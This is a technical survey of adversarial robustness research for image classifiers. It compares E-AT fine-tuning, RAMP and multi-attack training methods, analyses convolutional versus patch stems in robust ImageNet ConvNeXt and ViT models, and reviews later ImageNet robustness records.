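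"Quick" therefore describes only the added training. Three epochs of E-AT on ResNet-18 take eight minutes, but the l∞-robust network they start from also needs adversarial training. If that took 80 epochs, as in Croce and Hein's other ResNet-18 runs, the two stages together take about as long as E-AT from scratch, which gives practically the same union accuracy. Fine-tuning thus saves almost no time unless a robust model is already available to download, in which case it saves nearly all of it. Much of the method's value depends on developers publishing their robust models and on RobustBench collecting them.

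### Switching from one norm to another

Fine-tuning can also switch a network's robustness from one norm to another. Croce and Hein replaced E-AT with ordinary adversarial training for the new norm and kept the same short schedules. Both networks in the table were initially l∞-robust.

| Model | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, original | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
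| Fine-tuned against l2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned against l1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, original | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned against l2 | 71.5 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuned against l1 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |

The 70.2% robust accuracy against l1 attacks on CIFAR-10 beat the previous best by 9.9 points, although that result came from a much smaller ResNet-18 without extra data. The network's l∞ robust accuracy fell by almost half, to 33.9%. The l2-robust version of WideResNet-70-16 ended slightly lower against l1 attacks after the same fine-tuning, at 68.9%, even though it had already reached 34.6% before fine-tuning.

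Fine-tuning an l2-robust network for l∞ is harder than the reverse. The l2-robust WideResNet-70-16 reached 58.5% robust accuracy in l∞ after three epochs, 7.1 points less than the network trained for l∞ from scratch. When the l∞-robust network was fine-tuned for l2, the gap was only 1.7 points (80.0% against 81.7%). This fits the observation that l∞ is the hardest threat on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning against l1 attacks raised XCiT-S's l1 accuracy from 2.7% to 33.9%, 5.5 points higher than with E-AT. But its l∞ accuracy fell to 25.2%, so its union accuracy must be below the 26.7% it reached with E-AT. If only l2 attacks matter, fine-tuning against l2 alone is better than E-AT, because l2 accuracy is the same and clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

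*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023), which Hein did not co-author, averages the weights of networks fine-tuned for different norms. This lets a user shift the balance between norms without further training. On CIFAR-10, it gave a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for MAX.

### RAMP

The main criticism of E-AT fine-tuning is that the network loses robustness it already had. Jiang and Gagandeep Singh tracked a CIFAR-10 network on its training images and found that it lost much of its l∞ robustness in the first epoch. Croce and Hein's own test results also show an early loss. The l∞ robustness of their l∞-robust ResNet-50 fell from 50.9% to 46.6% after one epoch, and only slightly further, to 46.0%, after three.

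Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, tries to prevent this by tying the network's answers under the new attack to its answers under the old one. Call the norm that the network already withstands q and the new norm r. For every batch, RAMP does the following:

1. Attack each image twice, once in norm q and once in norm r.
2. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under the q attack.
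3. For those images, penalise any difference between the class probabilities under the two attacks.
4. For all images, also train on whichever of the two attacks gives the higher loss, as MAX does.

The complete loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(L_q^{(i)},L_r^{(i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{n_c}\sum_{i\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_q^{(i)}\,\|\,p_r^{(i)}\big)$$

where N is the batch size, C is the set of n_c images from the second step, and p_q and p_r are the predicted class probabilities under the two attacks. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The weight λ is 0.5 for fine-tuning. When training from scratch, Jiang and Singh also blend in the parts of ordinary, attack-free weight updates that point in a similar direction to the adversarial ones.

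RAMP takes about twice as long as E-AT because it runs two attacks per image. On an A100 GPU, an epoch with WideResNet-70-16 took 7,258 seconds for RAMP, 3,486 for E-AT and 10,330 for MAX. For XCiT-S on ImageNet, it took 22.6 hours with RAMP and 10.6 with E-AT.

The table compares union accuracy in percent for the same l∞-robust starting models. E-AT appears twice because Jiang and Singh reran it. The two CIFAR-10 entries for WideResNet-28-10 are different developers' networks.

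| Starting model | E-AT, Croce and Hein | E-AT, Jiang and Singh | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |

RAMP wins every comparison in Jiang and Singh's own runs. It also beats Croce and Hein's figures on the larger CIFAR-10 networks and XCiT-S, but not on either ResNet-50. The discrepancy is partly due to different tests. Jiang and Singh used the full AutoAttack on all CIFAR-10 test images, while Croce and Hein used two versions of APGD on 1,000 images.

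That probably doesn't explain a gap of almost four points on ImageNet. Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned with smaller batches and lower learning rates, half of Croce and Hein's for ResNet-50 and a fifth for XCiT-S. Their E-AT networks kept slightly more clean accuracy and gained less in l1, as one would expect from networks that moved less from their starting point. RAMP might also gain from a higher learning rate, so its true lead on ImageNet is uncertain.

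On WideResNet-70-16, RAMP's l∞ and l1 accuracies are within 0.3 points of E-AT's, but its union accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The RAMP network therefore doesn't resist either attack much more often, but the images on which it resists them overlap more, which is the effect RAMP was meant to have. On XCiT-S, RAMP gains 6.2 points in l1 but is 2.4 points below E-AT both in l∞, the norm it was meant to protect, and in clean accuracy.

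Because RAMP takes longer per epoch, epoch-by-epoch comparisons also favor it. On ResNet-18, five epochs of RAMP gave 43.6%, while ten epochs of E-AT, which take about as long, gave 42.8%. After three epochs, MSD, which takes about as long per epoch as RAMP, reached 42.6%, and RAMP with its usual λ reached 42.9%. RAMP looks like a real but small improvement on small networks and a more useful one on large networks.

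Jiang and Singh also object that E-AT doesn't adapt to other radii. In their clearest example, with an l2 radius of 1.5, fine-tuning gave 31.5% with E-AT and 36.9% with RAMP. RAMP chooses its two norms by the volume of their balls, so here it trained on l2 and l∞. The example is a little unfair to E-AT because it doesn't meet Croce and Hein's condition for leaving out l2. But RAMP also led by 1.3 to 3.3 points in six other settings with non-standard radii that do meet the condition.

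Neither paper tests the ImageNet models that Naman Singh, Croce and Hein published in 2023, which have a convolutional stem, a set of first layers that shrink the image through several small overlapping convolutions. These results therefore don't show how much union accuracy those stronger l∞-robust models would gain from an epoch of E-AT or RAMP.

*S2O* adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights to RAMP. At two sets of non-standard radii, it raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 59.1% to 59.9% and from 37.1% to 37.5%. The RAMP baselines are for training from scratch, so these results don't show that the penalty helps fine-tuning. Without repeated runs, gains this small could also be due to chance.

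### Many attacks and new attacks

Fine-tuning one batch at a time requires choosing which attack to use next, which becomes harder with more attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a ResNet-18 against 21 attacks. Three are the usual norm attacks, and the others include fog, blur, JPEG compression and an attack guided by a model of human perception.

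Calibrated adversarial sampling treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. It scores each attack by how quickly training on it has recently lowered the loss under that attack, and by how the losses under the other attacks changed meanwhile. Rarely used attacks get a bonus, which helps keep their scores up to date. E-AT's rule, by contrast, uses only the current error under each attack.

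When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an l∞-robust network on one attack after another, training on fog-like and other visual attacks often reduced robustness in the three norms, and the losses outweighed the gains overall, which is a reason to track side effects. But on CIFAR-10, the more elaborate rule, calibrated adversarial sampling, reached an average robust accuracy of 51.8%, while E-AT's rule extended to all 21 attacks reached 51.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The starting network had 33.5%, so almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on many attacks, whichever rule was used.

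Calibrated adversarial sampling did better on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with a robust accuracy of 57.8% against 56.3%. It also had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. PCGrad, which computes every attack at every step and removes conflicts between their gradients, reached 52.1% on CIFAR-10 but took about 20 times as long. These robust accuracies are weighted averages over attacks, so they can't be compared with union accuracies, and a method could score well while remaining weak against one attack.

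A defender may not know all the attacks at the start. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a deployed model whose owner learns of new attacks one by one. The owner accepts weaker protection for a short grace period after each discovery, then expects the model to withstand the new attack and all earlier ones. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning suits this situation, and Dai and colleagues use a generalised version of E-AT's sampling rule as one of their baselines.

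Their addition is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, the raw class scores before they become probabilities. It rests on a bound for the difference between the average losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks:

$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here d₁(x_i) and d₂(x_i) are the largest distances by which the two attacks can move the logits for image x_i. M depends on how steeply the loss changes with the logits, and D is an error term that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the two losses must be close, even if neither threat model contains the other. But before a new attack appears, the owner can only reduce the distance for the known one, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee protection against the new one.

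Dai and colleagues tested the penalty with 100 epochs of initial training and 10 epochs of fine-tuning for each new attack. It raised union accuracy across l2 attacks, small spatial distortions and changes of colour by 5.48 points over the same procedure without it. A version that needs less compute, which measures how random noise moves the logits, helped in the initial training. But during fine-tuning the penalty had to use real attacks to preserve the earlier robustness, and it then added as much as 7.85 points.

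## Architecture and training choices for robust ImageNet models

Short fine-tuning needs a good network to start from, and few existed for ImageNet. XCiT-S, which gave the best union accuracy on that dataset, withstood l∞ attacks on only 41.7% of the images. Singh and colleagues set out to train better networks and to find out whether transformers or modern convolutional networks are more robust, a question on which researchers disagreed.

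A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, and uses attention layers to combine information across tokens. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and shrinks it in stages. ConvNeXt, the convolutional network in this comparison, is a redesign of ResNet that uses several ideas from transformers. Singh and colleagues also tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, a hybrid that turns the image into tokens as a ViT does but processes them with convolutions instead of attention.

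All the networks are trained only against l∞ attacks of radius 4/255, with two APGD steps per image. The tests also include l2 attacks of radius 2 and l1 attacks of radius 75, both unseen in training. The E-AT paper used an l1 radius of 255 on ImageNet, so its l1 figures are not comparable with these. For example, the same XCiT-S model scores 2.7% at radius 255 and 22.7% at radius 75.

### Patch stems and convolutional stems

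The stem is the first part of the network and shrinks the image before the main layers process it. A standard ViT has a patch stem, a single convolution whose 16 × 16 filter moves 16 pixels at a time, so the patches it covers don't overlap. It turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid. ConvNeXt does the same with 4 × 4 patches and gets a 56 × 56 grid.

The convolutional stem, which Tete Xiao and colleagues had proposed for ordinary ViT training, reaches the 14 × 14 grid in four steps. Each step is a 3 × 3 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so the width shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values, and GELU, a smooth activation function, follow each convolution. Four steps would shrink the image too much for ConvNeXt, so Singh and colleagues designed a two-step stem that reduces the width from 224 to 112 to 56.

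Each position in the resulting grid depends on a region of 7 × 7 pixels in ConvNeXt and 31 × 31 in a ViT, and the regions of neighbouring positions overlap. The new stem adds 0.1% to the parameters and 2.9% to the computation of ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt in the study. For ViT-S, which is similar in size, it adds 3.3% to the parameters and 8.1% to the computation.

### The training recipe

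The baseline is 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation. Singh and colleagues then make three changes, one on top of the other:

1. Start from a network that already classifies ordinary ImageNet pictures well.
2. Add heavy augmentation, which distorts images at random, blends pairs of them, pastes parts of one into another and erases rectangles.
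3. Train for 300 epochs.

Other groups had seen adversarial training collapse or diverge under heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt this way from random weights, but succeeded when they started from a well-trained classifier. Starting from a classifier pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset brought no further gain.

The table follows ConvNeXt-T through these changes. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem.

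| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 64.0 / 64.2 | 37.1 / 37.6 | 28.9 / 40.2 | 8.8 / 18.6 |
| + standard pre-training | 69.4 / 69.1 | 41.6 / 42.2 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 18.9 / 19.7 |
| + heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 69.1 | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.1 / 47.8 | 14.9 / 24.6 |
| + 300 epochs | 72.4 / 72.7 | 48.6 / 49.5 | 38.0 / 48.4 | 14.9 / 24.5 |

Almost all of the l∞ improvement comes from the recipe. It adds 11.5 points with the patch stem, and switching to the convolutional stem adds another 0.9.

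The recipe also needs relatively little training for what it achieves. With the convolutional stem, 50 epochs of one-step training gave 46.4% in l∞. An earlier ConvNeXt-T by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues reached 44.4% after 110 epochs of one-step training, although this comparison leaves out the standard pre-training.

### How much the stem helps against unseen attacks

When training starts from random weights, replacing ConvNeXt-T's patch stem with a convolutional stem raises l2 accuracy by 11.3 points. After standard pre-training, the two stems perform equally well, so pre-training helped the patch-stem model as much as replacing the stem did. Heavy augmentation puts the convolutional stem ahead again, raising its l2 accuracy and lowering that of the patch stem.

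The final ten-point gap depends partly on the training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T also has a patch stem, but they trained it with light augmentation, and it scores 45.3% in l2 and 21.8% in l1. These scores are much closer to those of the convolutional-stem network than to those of Singh and colleagues' patch-stem network. Someone who has to keep the patch stem may get better robustness to unseen norms with lighter augmentation, but would lose some l∞ robustness.

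The 100 extra epochs of ordinary training that the convolutional-stem networks received don't explain their gain. No pre-trained versions of these networks existed, so Singh and colleagues copied the main network's weights, initialized the stem randomly and trained the whole network for those epochs. When they skipped this training in a test of stem designs, l2 accuracy was again 47.8%.

The convolutional stem also makes a difference at every stage of the recipe for the other two small architectures, ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt. By the final stage, it raises ViT-S's robust accuracy from 37.5% to 50.4% in l2 and from 44.0% to 48.1% in l∞. It raises isotropic ConvNeXt's from 36.6% to 49.2% in l2.

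The effect is less consistent in larger networks. These figures are for 50 epochs of adversarial training, with the patch stem first and the convolutional stem second.

| Model | Parameters | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 52.3 → 52.4 | 43.8 → 50.9 | 19.5 → 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 54.3 → 54.4 | 48.5 → 50.1 | 23.7 → 24.8 |
| ViT-M | 39 million | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 50.6 | 29.2 → 28.1 |
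| ViT-B | 87 million | 50.0 → 52.6 | 52.1 → 54.4 | 33.1 → 31.2 |

Only ConvNeXt-S still gains a lot of l2 accuracy, and both ViTs lose l1 accuracy. The claim that the stem helps more against unseen attacks than against l∞ holds for the small networks, but not for ViT-B. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because different developers had trained the three ViTs' starting weights with different recipes.

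### Searching for the cause

Singh and colleagues tested several variants of the ConvNeXt-T stem. A single 7 × 7 convolution that moves four pixels at a time has overlapping windows but still shrinks the image in one step. Its l2 robust accuracy was 38.4%, practically the same as the patch stem's 38.1%. Shrinking the image in two steps, with a 7 × 7 filter followed by a 3 × 3 one, gave 38.8%. Accuracy was much higher only when the first filter was smaller, at 44.2% for 5 × 5 and 47.8% for 3 × 3.

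Two other results are evidence against the apparent advantage of small filters. The stems in this test started adversarial training from random weights, and when Singh and colleagues first trained the whole network normally, the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions performed equally well. On ViT-S, a stem of two 7 × 7 convolutions did almost as well in l2 as one of four 3 × 3 convolutions (46.2% against 46.3%) and better in l1 (32.3% against 27.0%), though it was 3 points worse in l∞.

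They also ran the reverse test on InternImage, a recent network with a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left l∞ accuracy at 47.0% but lowered l2 accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. The convolutional stem is again more robust, but the effect is about a seventh of that on ConvNeXt-T.

Croce and Hein (2022) had earlier found the opposite. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, they turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt step by step and trained each version briefly against l∞. Replacing the ResNet's stem with a patch stem raised l2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% but barely changed l∞ accuracy. The ResNet stem is convolutional too, but consists of one 7 × 7 convolution and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. So a patch stem can be much better than some convolutional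 stems.

In the same experiment, changes unrelated to the stem also had large effects on l2 accuracy. One change to the shape of the network's blocks lowered it from 39.3% to 28.9%. Removing "layer scale", a learned rescaling of each block's output, raised the finished ConvNeXt-T from 29.5% to 36.7%. Robustness to unseen norms appears to be a by-product of l∞ training that many small design choices can disturb. The stem's effect is credible because it recurs in three small architectures, but the stem may be only one of several such choices.

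Singh and colleagues leave open what causes the gain in l2 and l1 robustness, and later work has explained it only in part. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept a 4 × 4 filter in a ResNet-50 stem and reduced its stride from four pixels to three, two and then one. Accuracy under l∞ attack rose steadily from 31.7% to 33.2%, which they attribute to overlap between filter positions and more gradual downsampling. They did not test l2 or l1 attacks.

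The same group's earlier *RobArch* (2023) may resolve the conflict with the ResNet experiment. It found that a patch stem was only slightly more robust than the original ResNet stem, while removing the max pooling and delaying downsampling improved robustness significantly. The ResNet stem's weakness could therefore be its pooling rather than its convolution.

Aliasing is another possible explanation for the stem's effect on ConvNeXt-T. When a network samples an image too coarsely, fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, which an attacker might exploit. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) reduced aliasing in adversarially trained networks and improved l2 robustness with little or no loss in l∞, a result similar to the stem's effect. A stem that shrinks the image gradually could alias less, but its learned filters may not remove the fine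 detail first. A direct test would have to measure aliasing in both stems.

A theorem in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) limits how much random noise can pass through the stem's filter. If a k × k filter smooths the image, the share of noise energy that passes through is at most C/k² for some constant C, so doubling the filter's width cuts the bound to a quarter. This seems to favour large filters against random noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that passes through the filter, so the theorem neither contradicts nor explains the ConvNeXt results.

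### ConvNeXt against ViT

The table compares the best large networks, all with 87 to 89 million parameters. The two by Chang Liu and colleagues come from a study that appeared at about the same time. Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows.

| Model | Epochs, attack steps | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 250, 2 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
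| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250, 2 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250, 3 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (Liu) | 300, 3 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| Swin-B (Liu) | 300, 3 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |

When both are trained the same way for l∞ robustness, ViT-B scores 1.5 points lower than ConvNeXt-B against l∞ attacks, but 7.2 points higher against l2 and 8.7 points higher against l1. ViT-B therefore looks like the better choice if the attacker can choose the norm.

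Attention may not be the reason ViT-S is more robust than ConvNeXt-T in l1. Among the small networks with a convolutional stem, Isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention layers, yet it reaches 27.8% in l1, against 26.7% for ViT-S and 24.5% for ConvNeXt-T. Like ViT-S, it uses a coarse grid of tokens that stays the same size throughout the network.

Singh and colleagues' 56.3% robust accuracy in l∞ was a clear advance over the best previous model, a ViT-B with 53.5%. Their lead over Liu and colleagues' Swin-B, which had 56.2%, is only six images out of 5,000. Singh and colleagues used fewer epochs of adversarial training, though they started from a pre-trained model, and their ConvNeXt-B is 4.7 points better in l2 than Liu and colleagues' version.

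### Adapting the finished models

The easiest improvement is to test at a higher resolution, which requires no training. The networks learn from images of 224 × 224 pixels, but testing the two-step ConvNeXt-B at 256 × 256 raises clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and l∞ accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is surprising, because the larger image gives an l∞ attacker 31% more values to change, each by the same amount. The benefit of a sharper image evidently outweighs this advantage, but only up to a point. At a radius of 8/255, testing at a resolution of 320 lowers robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

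Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned their models for 25 epochs at the larger radius of 8/255. ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for the previous best, an XCiT-L that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at that radius for 110 epochs. Even ConvNeXt-T, with about a quarter of XCiT-L's parameters, reached 29.6%. Fine-tuning accounts for only part of this robustness, since a ConvNeXt-B trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 reaches 30.4% at 8/255 without it. That model's clean accuracy is also 4.2 points higher than the fine-tuned network's.

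Transfer to other datasets worked less well. After 20 more epochs at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T beat XCiT-S on Flowers-102 by 50.9% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two model families were within a point of each other in robust accuracy, and the ConvNeXts were 2 to 5 points better in clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 result, 58.2%, is well below that of networks developed for CIFAR-10.

Robust ImageNet networks can also serve as backbones, the part of a larger system that extracts image features. Singh and colleagues point to their own work on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of the whole image.

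### The ImageNet record

Later records came mainly from larger models and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-g with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The model was trained only against l∞ attacks and reached robust accuracies of 71.0% for l∞, 70.4% for l2 and 46.7% for l1, with 83.9% clean accuracy. The previous l∞ record was 59.6%, from a Swin-L by Liu and colleagues.

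Their method, AdvXL, makes this feasible by training mostly on 84 × 84 pixel images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption, which a frozen language encoder turns into numbers. Even so, the training took about 12 times as much computation as training the Swin-L.

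Wang and colleagues' intermediate runs show the effects of model size and data separately. With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to ViT-H, a network several times larger, raised accuracy under a simpler l∞ attack from 52.5% to 54.9%. With DataComp-1B and a much longer training schedule, ViT-H reached 68.2%. The better architecture also changed, from ConvNeXt-B, which beat ViT-B by 1.7 points with ImageNet alone, to ViT-L, which beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with 400 million web images added.

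ViT-g has an ordinary patch stem, but its l2 accuracy nearly equals its l∞ accuracy. With enough data, a convolutional stem seems unnecessary for good transfer to l2. Resolution may explain part of this, because ViT-g finished training at 336 × 336 pixels, where a fixed l2 or l1 budget is a weaker attack. This effect can be large. Wang and colleagues list the Tübingen group's larger ConvNeXt-L at 47.0% l2 accuracy at a resolution of 224 and 56.2% at 320.

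Before AdvXL, when models were all trained on the same 1.3 million images, the training recipe accounted for most of the gains in robustness. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained for 50 epochs, passed the earlier record of 53.5% even with its patch stem, and switching to a convolutional stem added almost nothing to its l∞ robustness.

The highest published l∞ accuracy on ImageNet in late 2026 appears to be 71.54%, reported by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They credit larger models and many generated training images. Such records may be somewhat inflated, since Pan, Tang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic training images can closely resemble the benchmark's test images.

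RobustBench doesn't seem to list either of the 71% models. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counts 30 ImageNet models there, the best of which reaches about 64%. Their clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

Researchers still use Liu and colleagues' networks as leading examples of robust models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images for which pairs of these networks gave different answers with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the same images, 17 other robust models from RobustBench matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.
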